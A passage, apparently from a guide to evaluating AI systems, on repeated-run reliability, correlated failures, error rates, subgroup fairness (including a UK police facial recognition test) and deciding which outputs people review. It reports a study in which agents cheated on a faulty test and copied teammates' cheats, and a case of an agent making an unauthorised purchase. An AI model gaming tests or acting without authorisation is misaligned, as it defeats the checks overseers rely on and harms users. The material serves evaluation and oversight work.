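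These results partly support the objection. Single-try accuracy and the stricter measure rank the 18 models in the same order, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, so a buyer choosing between models for simple questions would learn little from the repeated runs. But the buyer also has to decide whether the best model is good enough to work unchecked, which depends on the pattern of failures. Across the 18 models, prompts that always failed and prompts that failed only sometimes each accounted for about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure.

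Repeated runs can also show improvements that pass@k does not measure. When the researchers raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort, its chance of answering a whole family correctly 16 times rose from 35% to 68%, but its chance of at least one success per family was close to 100% at both settings. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

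The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail easy questions in general. On the original question in each family, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct, even after the researchers had kept only families whose original question at least three of four people solved. The best models scored higher on a single try. The researchers did not ask the same people the same question repeatedly, so the study cannot show whether people are more consistent than models.

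### Failures that happen together

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that trials of a task are independent. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent when they share an environment. If a server runs out of memory, every trial on it may fail, and the evaluator could mistake one fault for a pattern in the agent's behaviour.

Different models can also fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with only 11 of 324 answers to the other three prompts in the family. On such a question, a second model would be a weak check on the first.

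Agents that work together can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could read their teammates' earlier code, and that code included a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of those that saw the cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

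Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the shared record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

An average rate can hide this kind of dependence. For example, 7% of all agents might cheat across many teams of 16. If they cheat independently, about three teams in ten million will have a majority of cheaters. If cheating always spreads to the whole team, 7% of teams will consist entirely of cheaters. A majority vote among a team's agents would protect against cheating in the first case but not in the second.

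Vaid's percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents cheat, because every problem contained a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The results also varied widely by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

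The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. If the invented retailer ran 20 refund assistants that could read one another's past decisions, the others might treat one wrongly approved claim as a precedent. The retailer would have to test the assistants as a team, with the shared record they would have in production. It should reset that record between tests and treat each team as one cluster when calculating the standard error.

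## False positives, false negatives and performance in subgroups

A system that approves or refuses requests can make two kinds of error, and a single failure rate counts both the same way. For the refund assistant, a refusal counts as a positive, so refusing a customer who deserves the money is a false positive, and paying a customer who doesn't qualify is a false negative.

Suppose 200 of the invented retailer's 10,000 daily requests are ineligible for a refund. The assistant refuses 180 of these, but also refuses 294 of the 9,800 eligible requests.

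| | Assistant refuses | Assistant approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible requests | 180 correct refusals | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| Eligible requests | 294 false positives | 9,506 correct approvals | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come from this table, and each divides by a different total:

- False-negative rate: 20 / 200 = 10% of ineligible requests
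- False-positive rate: 294 / 9,800 = 3% of eligible requests
- Precision, the share of refusals that are right: 180 / 474 = 38%
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: 9,686 / 10,000 = 96.9%

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for graders, since an assistant that approved every request would score 98%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of refusals that are wrong. The system refuses only 3% of valid claims, but 62% of the claims it refuses are valid. An evaluator who reports either figure should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

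### How rare cases lower precision

Most refusals are wrong because eligible requests outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are ineligible, then

precision = (1 − false-negative rate) × b / [(1 − false-negative rate) × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)]

The invented assistant's two error rates stay the same in every row of this table.

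| Ineligible requests | Correct refusals a day | Wrong refusals a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 294 | 38% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 299 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 300 | 3% |

If a fraud campaign ended and the share of ineligible requests fell from 2% to 1%, precision would drop by a third or more even though the assistant had not changed. Test sets can have the opposite effect and make precision look higher than it is on real traffic. On a set with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible requests, about 97% of the same assistant's refusals would be right. If the requests of each kind are typical, the two error rates carry over from such a set to real traffic, but precision does not.

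### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Many systems compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the invented assistant gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and refuses any request that scores 50 or more. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires scores that separate the two kinds of request more clearly.

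The best threshold depends on what each error costs. In the table, a wrong refusal costs $20, and the last two columns compare two possible costs of a wrong approval.

| Refuse at a score of | False negatives a day | False positives a day | Daily cost if a wrong approval costs $60 | Daily cost if it costs $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 980 | $20,080 | $22,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 294 | $7,080 | $11,880 |
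| 70 | 50 | 98 | $4,960 | $16,960 |
| 90 | 110 | 20 | $7,000 | $33,400 |
| Never refuse | 200 | 0 | $12,000 | $60,000 |

Among these options, 70 is best at the lower cost and 50 at the higher one. A general rule explains why. If a request has probability q of being ineligible, refusing it costs (1 − q) × the cost of a wrong refusal on average, while approving it costs q × the cost of a wrong approval. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

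q > cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong approval)

If refusing an eligible request costs $20 and approving an ineligible one costs $60, the assistant should refuse requests that are more than 25% likely to be ineligible. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 approves another 226 requests, of which 30 (13%) are ineligible, so the retailer should approve them. If approving an ineligible request costs $300 instead, the limit falls to about 6%, and the retailer should refuse those 226 requests.

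The result is only as good as the costs. A retailer that counts its own expenses will leave out the $40 that a wrongly refused customer loses, and will then set the threshold too low. As with grading criteria, the team should measure the error rates on different cases from the ones it used to choose the threshold. (A system can also send requests with middling scores to a person.)

### Finding the misses

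The retailer hears about many false positives without looking for them, because refused customers complain. Customers who receive money they were not entitled to rarely report it. If employees reviewed only the 474 refusals, they would find every false positive and none of the 20 false negatives, and might conclude that the assistant catches every ineligible claim.

To find the misses, somebody has to check requests that the assistant approved. This takes a large sample, because only 20 of the 9,526 approvals are wrong. A random sample of 400 approvals would have a 43% chance of containing none of them. If it contained none, the retailer could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that at most about 71 ineligible requests a day get through. With 180 caught, the false-negative rate could still be as high as 28%.

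It is more efficient to focus the checks on approvals that came close to refusal. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 1,000 approved requests with the highest suspicion scores. Checking 400 of those would find about six misses, which the evaluator can weight as in importance sampling. The evaluator still needs to check some low-scoring approvals at random, because a type of fraud that the assistant doesn't recognise at all will get a low score.

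In other settings, mistaken refusals are the errors that are hard to detect. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so it cannot count its false positives unless it lends to some applicants it would normally refuse.

### Choosing groups and getting the data

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. An overall false-positive rate of 3% could mean 12.5% for the 5% of the invented retailer's customers who write in Spanish and 2.5% for the rest.

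An evaluator cannot test every group, so it makes sense to start with those where there is reason to expect worse results, such as customers who write in a language that is rare in the model's training data. Even without such a reason, the evaluator should include groups protected by discrimination law and people whom an error would harm unusually badly. The evaluator should list the groups before seeing any results, because anyone who searches the results for a badly served group will probably find one.

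The retailer can see which language a customer writes in, but probably has no record of customers' ethnicity or disabilities. UK and EU data-protection law sets extra conditions for using data about ethnicity or health, so the retailer would need a legal basis before collecting any. It could test on volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of software used by British police, relied on 401 people who had consented to the use of their photos and described their own ethnicity and gender.

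Guessing people's groups from their names or postcodes is cheaper but makes differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have failure rates of 3% and 9%, and the guess is wrong for 20% of each group. The measured rates would be 4.2% and 7.8%, a gap of 3.6 percentage points instead of 6.

### Small samples and many comparisons

A group that makes up 5% of traffic will supply about 20 of 400 random requests. If the invented assistant handles all 20 correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Samples are even smaller for combinations of groups. Ten languages, four age bands and two genders make 80 combinations, with an average of five requests each.

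The usual remedy is to oversample the small group. If the retailer drew 400 requests from that group alone and found no failures, the upper limit on the group's failure rate would fall to about 0.75%. The retailer would then need to weight the results only when estimating the failure rate for all customers. Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. If 12 of 400 requests fail in one group and 24 of 400 in the other, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 5.9.

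When more data are unavailable, partial pooling can make the estimates steadier. It moves each group's observed rate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups furthest:

estimate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases from the group, and k is large when groups tend to have similar failure rates. If the overall failure rate is 3% and true rates typically vary between groups by about 1.9 points, k is about 80. Two failures in 20 requests, an observed rate of 10%, would then give an estimate of 4.4%. Forty failures in 400 requests, also 10%, would give 8.8%.

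Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide the group that the evaluator is looking for. If the assistant fails 10% of the small group, an estimate of 4.4% makes the problem look mild. Reporting the raw counts next to the pooled estimate lets readers see how much of that estimate comes from other groups' data.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups all have the same true failure rate, and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.25% here. This prevents most false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. Where data are plentiful, it is better to retest any group that appears to differ on fresh cases before drawing a conclusion.

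### Testing police facial recognition

The UK police test illustrates all these problems in a deployed system. Investigators can compare a picture of an unknown person, for instance from a security camera, with custody photos, which police take of people they detain. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, police make about 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million photos in the Police National Database. The software returns photos that look similar, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer review them.

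The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the version that police were using. It mixed photos of the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by gender and across three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. Because the researchers knew who was in the database, they could count misses, which police cannot do in an ordinary investigation.

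The first column of percentages shows how often the software returned the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns show the false-positive rate, the share of searches that returned someone even though the right person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
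|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The main finding was that, at a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. Testing ethnicity and gender separately would have missed this gap, since the rate was 5.5% for Black people overall and 3.8% for women overall.

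At a threshold of 0.9, no search produced a false positive, but the rate of false negatives became unequal across groups. The software failed to return the right person in 17.0% of searches for Black men and 1.0% of searches for Asian men. A report that gave only false positives would have made this threshold look fair to every group.

### How certain the differences are

The test included only 60 Black women, with several photos of each. The standard error of their 9.9% rate was 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is far above the rate for white women.

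The size of the ratio is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.8, but the lower rate probably reflects a single false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.75, where both groups had more errors, the ratio was about 12, and at 0.7 it was about 5. The difference in percentage points, which grew from about 10 to 57 as the threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.7, better shows how many more searches go wrong for Black women.

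The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons, saying that it had no need to. Dividing the usual 5% significance limit by its 12 main comparisons gives a stricter limit of about 0.4%. The differences in false positives between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, meet the stricter limit, with p-values below 0.1%. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same.) The overall difference between women and men has a p-value of 2.5% and does not meet it.

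One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. With a small enough sample, almost any system would meet this criterion. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-positive rates of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white people met it, but 60 women are too few to establish that the rates are equal. A safer criterion would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it.

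### From the test to real searches

A false positive directly affects somebody in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The harm therefore also depends on whose pictures police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrest numbers. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when every group was searched for equally often, but 9% after the weighting. White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. Black women were still heavily over-represented, since they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests.

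The percentages do not measure how often real searches go wrong. The volunteers came mostly from acting agencies, and their photos were generally clear, whereas pictures from security cameras are often poor. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search more chances of a false match at a given threshold. The results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

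### What happened after the test

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, about 15 months before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month.

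The fall from 56% to 14% combines right and wrong matches, so it does not show how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percentage points of correct matches. The loss in police use could have been much larger, because poor-quality pictures get lower scores even when the match is right. Police could have estimated it by investigating a random sample of the matches the higher threshold removed.

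The Home Office and the police council refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office said that the operational setting would return the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data-protection regulator, its deputy commissioner said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before.

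The Home Office had by then bought replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that this software made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale. Results differed between groups outside that range. At a stricter threshold of 7727, the software returned the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% of searches for Black women.

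This is a much better result, but the software scored perfectly on the same photos the laboratory had used to identify the range. The test included only 60 Black women, so the share of Black women whose photos cause a false match could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. In a second *Summary* (2025), the Home Office promises to consider other evidence when choosing the settings, and to monitor accuracy and fairness in use.

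The Home Office argued that manual checks protect people from the software's errors, but the laboratory did not test those checks. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. An official inspection later found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Without those records, the lack of reported errors is weak evidence that few occurred.

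The inspection counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the higher threshold, which suggests that police were still using a lower one. In November 2026, the government used the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) to announce plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

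### Why fairness measures conflict

Some reasonable standards of fairness contradict each other, so better data cannot settle every fairness question. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its maker replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica was comparing false-positive rates and the maker was comparing precision.

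The invented refund assistant shows why. It handles 10,000 requests from each of two groups, and 2% of group A's requests and 10% of group B's are ineligible.

| Group | Ineligible requests refused | Eligible requests refused | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 | 294 of 9,800 | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| B, with the same error rates as A | 900 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 10% | 3% | 77% |
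| B, with the same precision and false-negative rate as A | 900 of 1,000 | 1,470 of 9,000 | 10% | 16% | 38% |

When the error rates are equal, a refusal is twice as likely to be right in group B as in group A. To make precision equal while still catching 90% of ineligible claims in both groups, the assistant would have to either refuse 1,200 more eligible customers in group B or raise precision in group A to 77%. The second option would require it to wrongly refuse only 54 eligible requests in group A, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

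Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived the equation behind this conflict. Every set of decisions with at least one correct refusal satisfies

false-positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate but different base rates b, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false-positive rates must differ too. The exception is a system with 100% precision, which makes no false positives in either group.

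Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three fairness conditions. In each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% should turn out to be positive cases, and the same should hold for every other score. The average score among positive cases should be equal across groups, and so should the average score among negative cases. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the scores predict perfectly.

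One response is to choose the measure that matters most to the people an error would hurt. An eligible customer wants the same chance of a wrong refusal as anyone else, which favours equal false-positive rates. Precision matters more if each refusal leads to a fraud investigation, because investigators need to know how much suspicion a refusal justifies. The choice is moral and sometimes legal, so the evaluator should report all three measures for each group.

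Others prefer to apply one threshold to everyone, based on how much harm each type of error does, and to accept any resulting differences in error rates between groups. People with the same estimated risk then get the same decision. Separate thresholds could make false-positive rates more equal, but two customers with identical scores might get different decisions because of their group, and discrimination law may forbid that.

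Improving the system can help more than either choice. If the invented assistant could check a delivery company's records, it might make fewer errors of both kinds in both groups. The measures would still conflict, but the differences would affect fewer people. The retailer could also make errors less harmful by letting refused customers appeal quickly.

The base rates may be wrong. If employees have examined requests from group B more closely in the past, they will have found more ineligible ones, and part of the gap between 2% and 10% may come from that extra checking. The retailer can test this by checking a random sample of requests from each group equally thoroughly.

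## Deciding which outputs a person must review

When a system makes too many mistakes to run unsupervised, an organisation can have people check some of its outputs before they take effect. Each check costs money, and reviewers make mistakes too. The invented retailer therefore has to decide which of its 10,000 daily refund decisions employees should review, and then measure how many errors they catch.

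### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that a machine should hand a character to a person when the probability of misreading it is greater than the cost of handing it over divided by the cost of a misreading. If the person misses some errors, a review is worthwhile when

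probability of error × loss from an error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs the invented retailer $2 and employees catch 70% of the errors they see. If a mistake costs $40, a review is worthwhile when the probability of error is above about 7% (2 / (0.7 × 40)). If a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The retailer should therefore review a decision with a 1% chance of a $1,000 mistake, but not one with a 5% chance of a $40 mistake.

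Reviewers also spoil some decisions that were right. Call the probability of error p, the loss from an error L, the share of errors the reviewer catches c and the cost of the review C. If the reviewer spoils a share i of the correct decisions, and each of those costs M, a review is worthwhile when

p × c × L > C + (1 − p) × i × M

The table shows the lowest probability of error that justifies a review in the invented example.

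| Loss from an error | Reviewers spoil no correct decisions | They spoil 1%, and each costs as much as an error | They spoil 1%, and each costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 7.1% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.29% | 1.7% | 0.31% |

If reviewers spoil one correct decision in 100, the threshold for the expensive decisions rises about sixfold. When errors are rare, reviewers see so many correct decisions that spoiling even a small share of them outweighs the benefit of catching the errors. In the third column, a review does more harm than good whenever the probability of error is below about 1.4%, however large the loss.

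The last column shows that limiting what reviewers can do makes it worthwhile for the retailer to review decisions with a much lower probability of error. If reviewers can delay a payment or send it back, but cannot redirect it to another account, their mistakes will usually cause only a short delay and some annoyance.

### Calibration and discrimination

The retailer needs a probability of error for each decision to apply the rule. Many systems can produce a confidence score, and an evaluator has to check two of its properties.

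Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting tasks into bands of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and subtracting the weighted average gap from 1.

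Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 100% if every success scores above every failure, and 50% if the scores are no better than random guesses.

A system can have one property without the other. If the invented assistant is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but employees can't use its scores to choose which decisions to review.

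Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The retailer can grade a random sample of decisions from each band and replace the stated confidence with the observed accuracy. This takes a lot of grading when errors are expensive, because showing that a band's error rate is below 0.3% requires about 1,000 graded decisions without an error. This recalibration does not change which decisions rank above others, so it cannot improve discrimination.

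### Plotting errors against automation

One way to judge how useful a confidence score is is to rank all decisions by it and plot the error rate among those the system handles alone against the share it handles alone. The table gives four points on this curve for two invented assistants, each of which makes 300 errors in 10,000 decisions.

| Share handled automatically | Error rate with strong discrimination | Error rate with weak discrimination |
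|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.18% | 2.4% |

When confidence scores separate errors from correct decisions well, the 1,000 least confident decisions contain 180 errors, or 18%. If each error costs $40, reviewing these decisions costs $2,000 a day and prevents 126 errors that would have cost $5,040. The next 1,000 decisions contain 60 errors, or 6%, which is below the 7% threshold, so the retailer should accept them without review.

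The retailer is more likely to end up reviewing every decision or none when discrimination is weak. With weak discrimination, the 1,000 least confident decisions contain only 45 errors, or 4.5%, so no group reaches the threshold for review and all 300 errors reach customers. If each error cost $1,000, the retailer would review all 10,000 decisions under the rule, because even the most confident half would be wrong 2.4% of the time. With strong discrimination, it would review only 5,000.

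Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was poor in many of the earlier models but had improved noticeably in recent ones, with Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but on GAIA's open-ended research tasks it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Both properties were modestly worse on harder tasks.

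A newer model's confidence may therefore predict its overall failure rate more accurately without being any better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. The retailer has to measure discrimination on its own requests. If the assistant's confidence is a poor guide, the engineers can try other signals, such as whether repeated runs reach the same decision or whether the request involves a gift card.

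Hundreds of US hospitals have used a score with weak discrimination, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn staff about patients developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. A patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who checked only flagged patients would have spent most of their time on false alarms and still overlooked most sepsis cases.

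### Cases to review whatever the score

The cost rule depends on estimates of probability and loss, and for some decisions neither is reliable enough. It makes sense to send these decisions to a person even when the system's confidence is high. The examples come from the invented refund assistant.

| Kind of case | Why the score is not enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible acts | Nobody can correct the mistake after a complaint | Permanently deleting a customer's account |
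| Severe possible harm | The acceptable probability of error is too low to verify | A batch of refunds to thousands of customers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The evaluator measured calibration on other kinds of request | A claim under a law that took effect last week |
| Contested decisions | The customer may have facts that the system lacked or ignored | An appeal against a refused refund |

These exceptions are most clearly necessary when the potential harm is severe. If a mistake would cost $1 million, a $2 review is worthwhile whenever the probability of error is above about one in 350,000. To show that the assistant's error rate was lower than that, the retailer would need about a million decisions without an error. Its managers could not check any confidence score well enough to justify skipping the review.

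Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest to identify automatically, since mistaking a new situation for a familiar one can make a system confident. Simple rules can catch some of them. For example, the retailer could send employees every request that concerns a product launched in the past month or is in a language for which it has graded too few decisions.

These rules need to be narrow. If employees spent four minutes on each of the 10,000 requests, the retailer would need 667 hours of work a day, or more than 80 full-time reviewers. If it hired fewer people and kept the same rules, each review would be shorter and less careful.

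The system must also not be able to skip the review. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. The retailer's payment software should therefore hold any payment that requires review until an employee releases it. Hsu and colleagues write that the person approving an action should see the specific resource it will affect. If a request shows only "Approve refund?", without the card number and the amount, the employee cannot notice a wrong payee.

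### How people respond to wrong advice

The invented example assumes a 70% catch rate, but real reviewers may do much worse. They tend to follow a system's advice even when their own knowledge should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

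The experiment does not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. Its advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Good advice may also have raised accuracy, so bad advice may not account for the whole gap. But even very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases with bad advice, so expertise alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

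Reviewers can also be misled when a system fails to warn them. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the invented retailer's reviewers caught 39% of errors instead of 70%, the threshold for reviewing a $40 decision would rise from about 7% to 13%, and some reviews that had seemed worthwhile would lose money. The study was small and its cases contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

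Training people about AI may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received either unaltered AI advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those given the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In a different experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI. The same problem is therefore likely when one employee checks the work of a respected colleague.

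### Why people miss rare errors

Another problem is that reviewers of a good system rarely see a mistake. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

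The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, they missed only 12%. They might have done better partly because they knew they were in a study and took more care.

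People miss the most when they review many cases and few of them have a problem, as in routine screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in the German programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

These studies concern pictures, and people who read refund decisions might behave differently. If the effect carries over, a reviewer's catch rate will fall as the system improves, and an organisation that measured the rate only once will come to overestimate it. The effect would also be another reason to choose outputs for review by risk. In the example with strong discrimination, an employee who reviewed random decisions would find three errors in every 100, while one who reviewed the 1,000 least confident decisions would find 18 in every 100, which should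 make it easier to stay alert.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone, presumably because people could not tell which of its answers to reject. Combining people and AI also tended to reduce performance on tasks that required a decision and improve it on tasks that required creating something, such as a text.

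A later trial by Goh and colleagues fits the pattern. As Sánchez reports, the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with either conventional reference sources or the same sources plus GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Members of the public in Bean's study also did much worse with a model than the model did alone.

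AI assistance has worked better when people look for something specific in an image. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily a person can check the output. A doctor can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, though none of the trials tested it.

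An employee who reads the same message and order record as the assistant, and is no better at applying the policy, will probably add little as a reviewer, but one who can also phone the courier or look at a photo of the kettle has information the assistant lacked. Before relying on reviews, the retailer should grade decisions on the same set of requests made by the assistant alone, by employees alone, and by employees reviewing the assistant's decisions. Models are now much stronger than GPT-4 was, so the assistant alone may well be the best of the three on many tasks.

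### Making reviews more effective

The most direct remedy is to plant errors. If the retailer inserts 100 wrong decisions into its employees' queue over a month and the employees catch 70, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. Planting errors also means that reviewers see mistakes more often. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. To find out how often reviewers change correct decisions to wrong ones, the retailer can have experts grade samples of the decisions reviewers changed and the decisions they left alone.

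As in the earlier test of the fraud filter, the planted errors must be as hard to spot as the assistant's real ones. The payment software must also stop any planted payment that a reviewer approves. If reviewers see many planted errors during the test, their catch rate may fall if the retailer later stops planting them.

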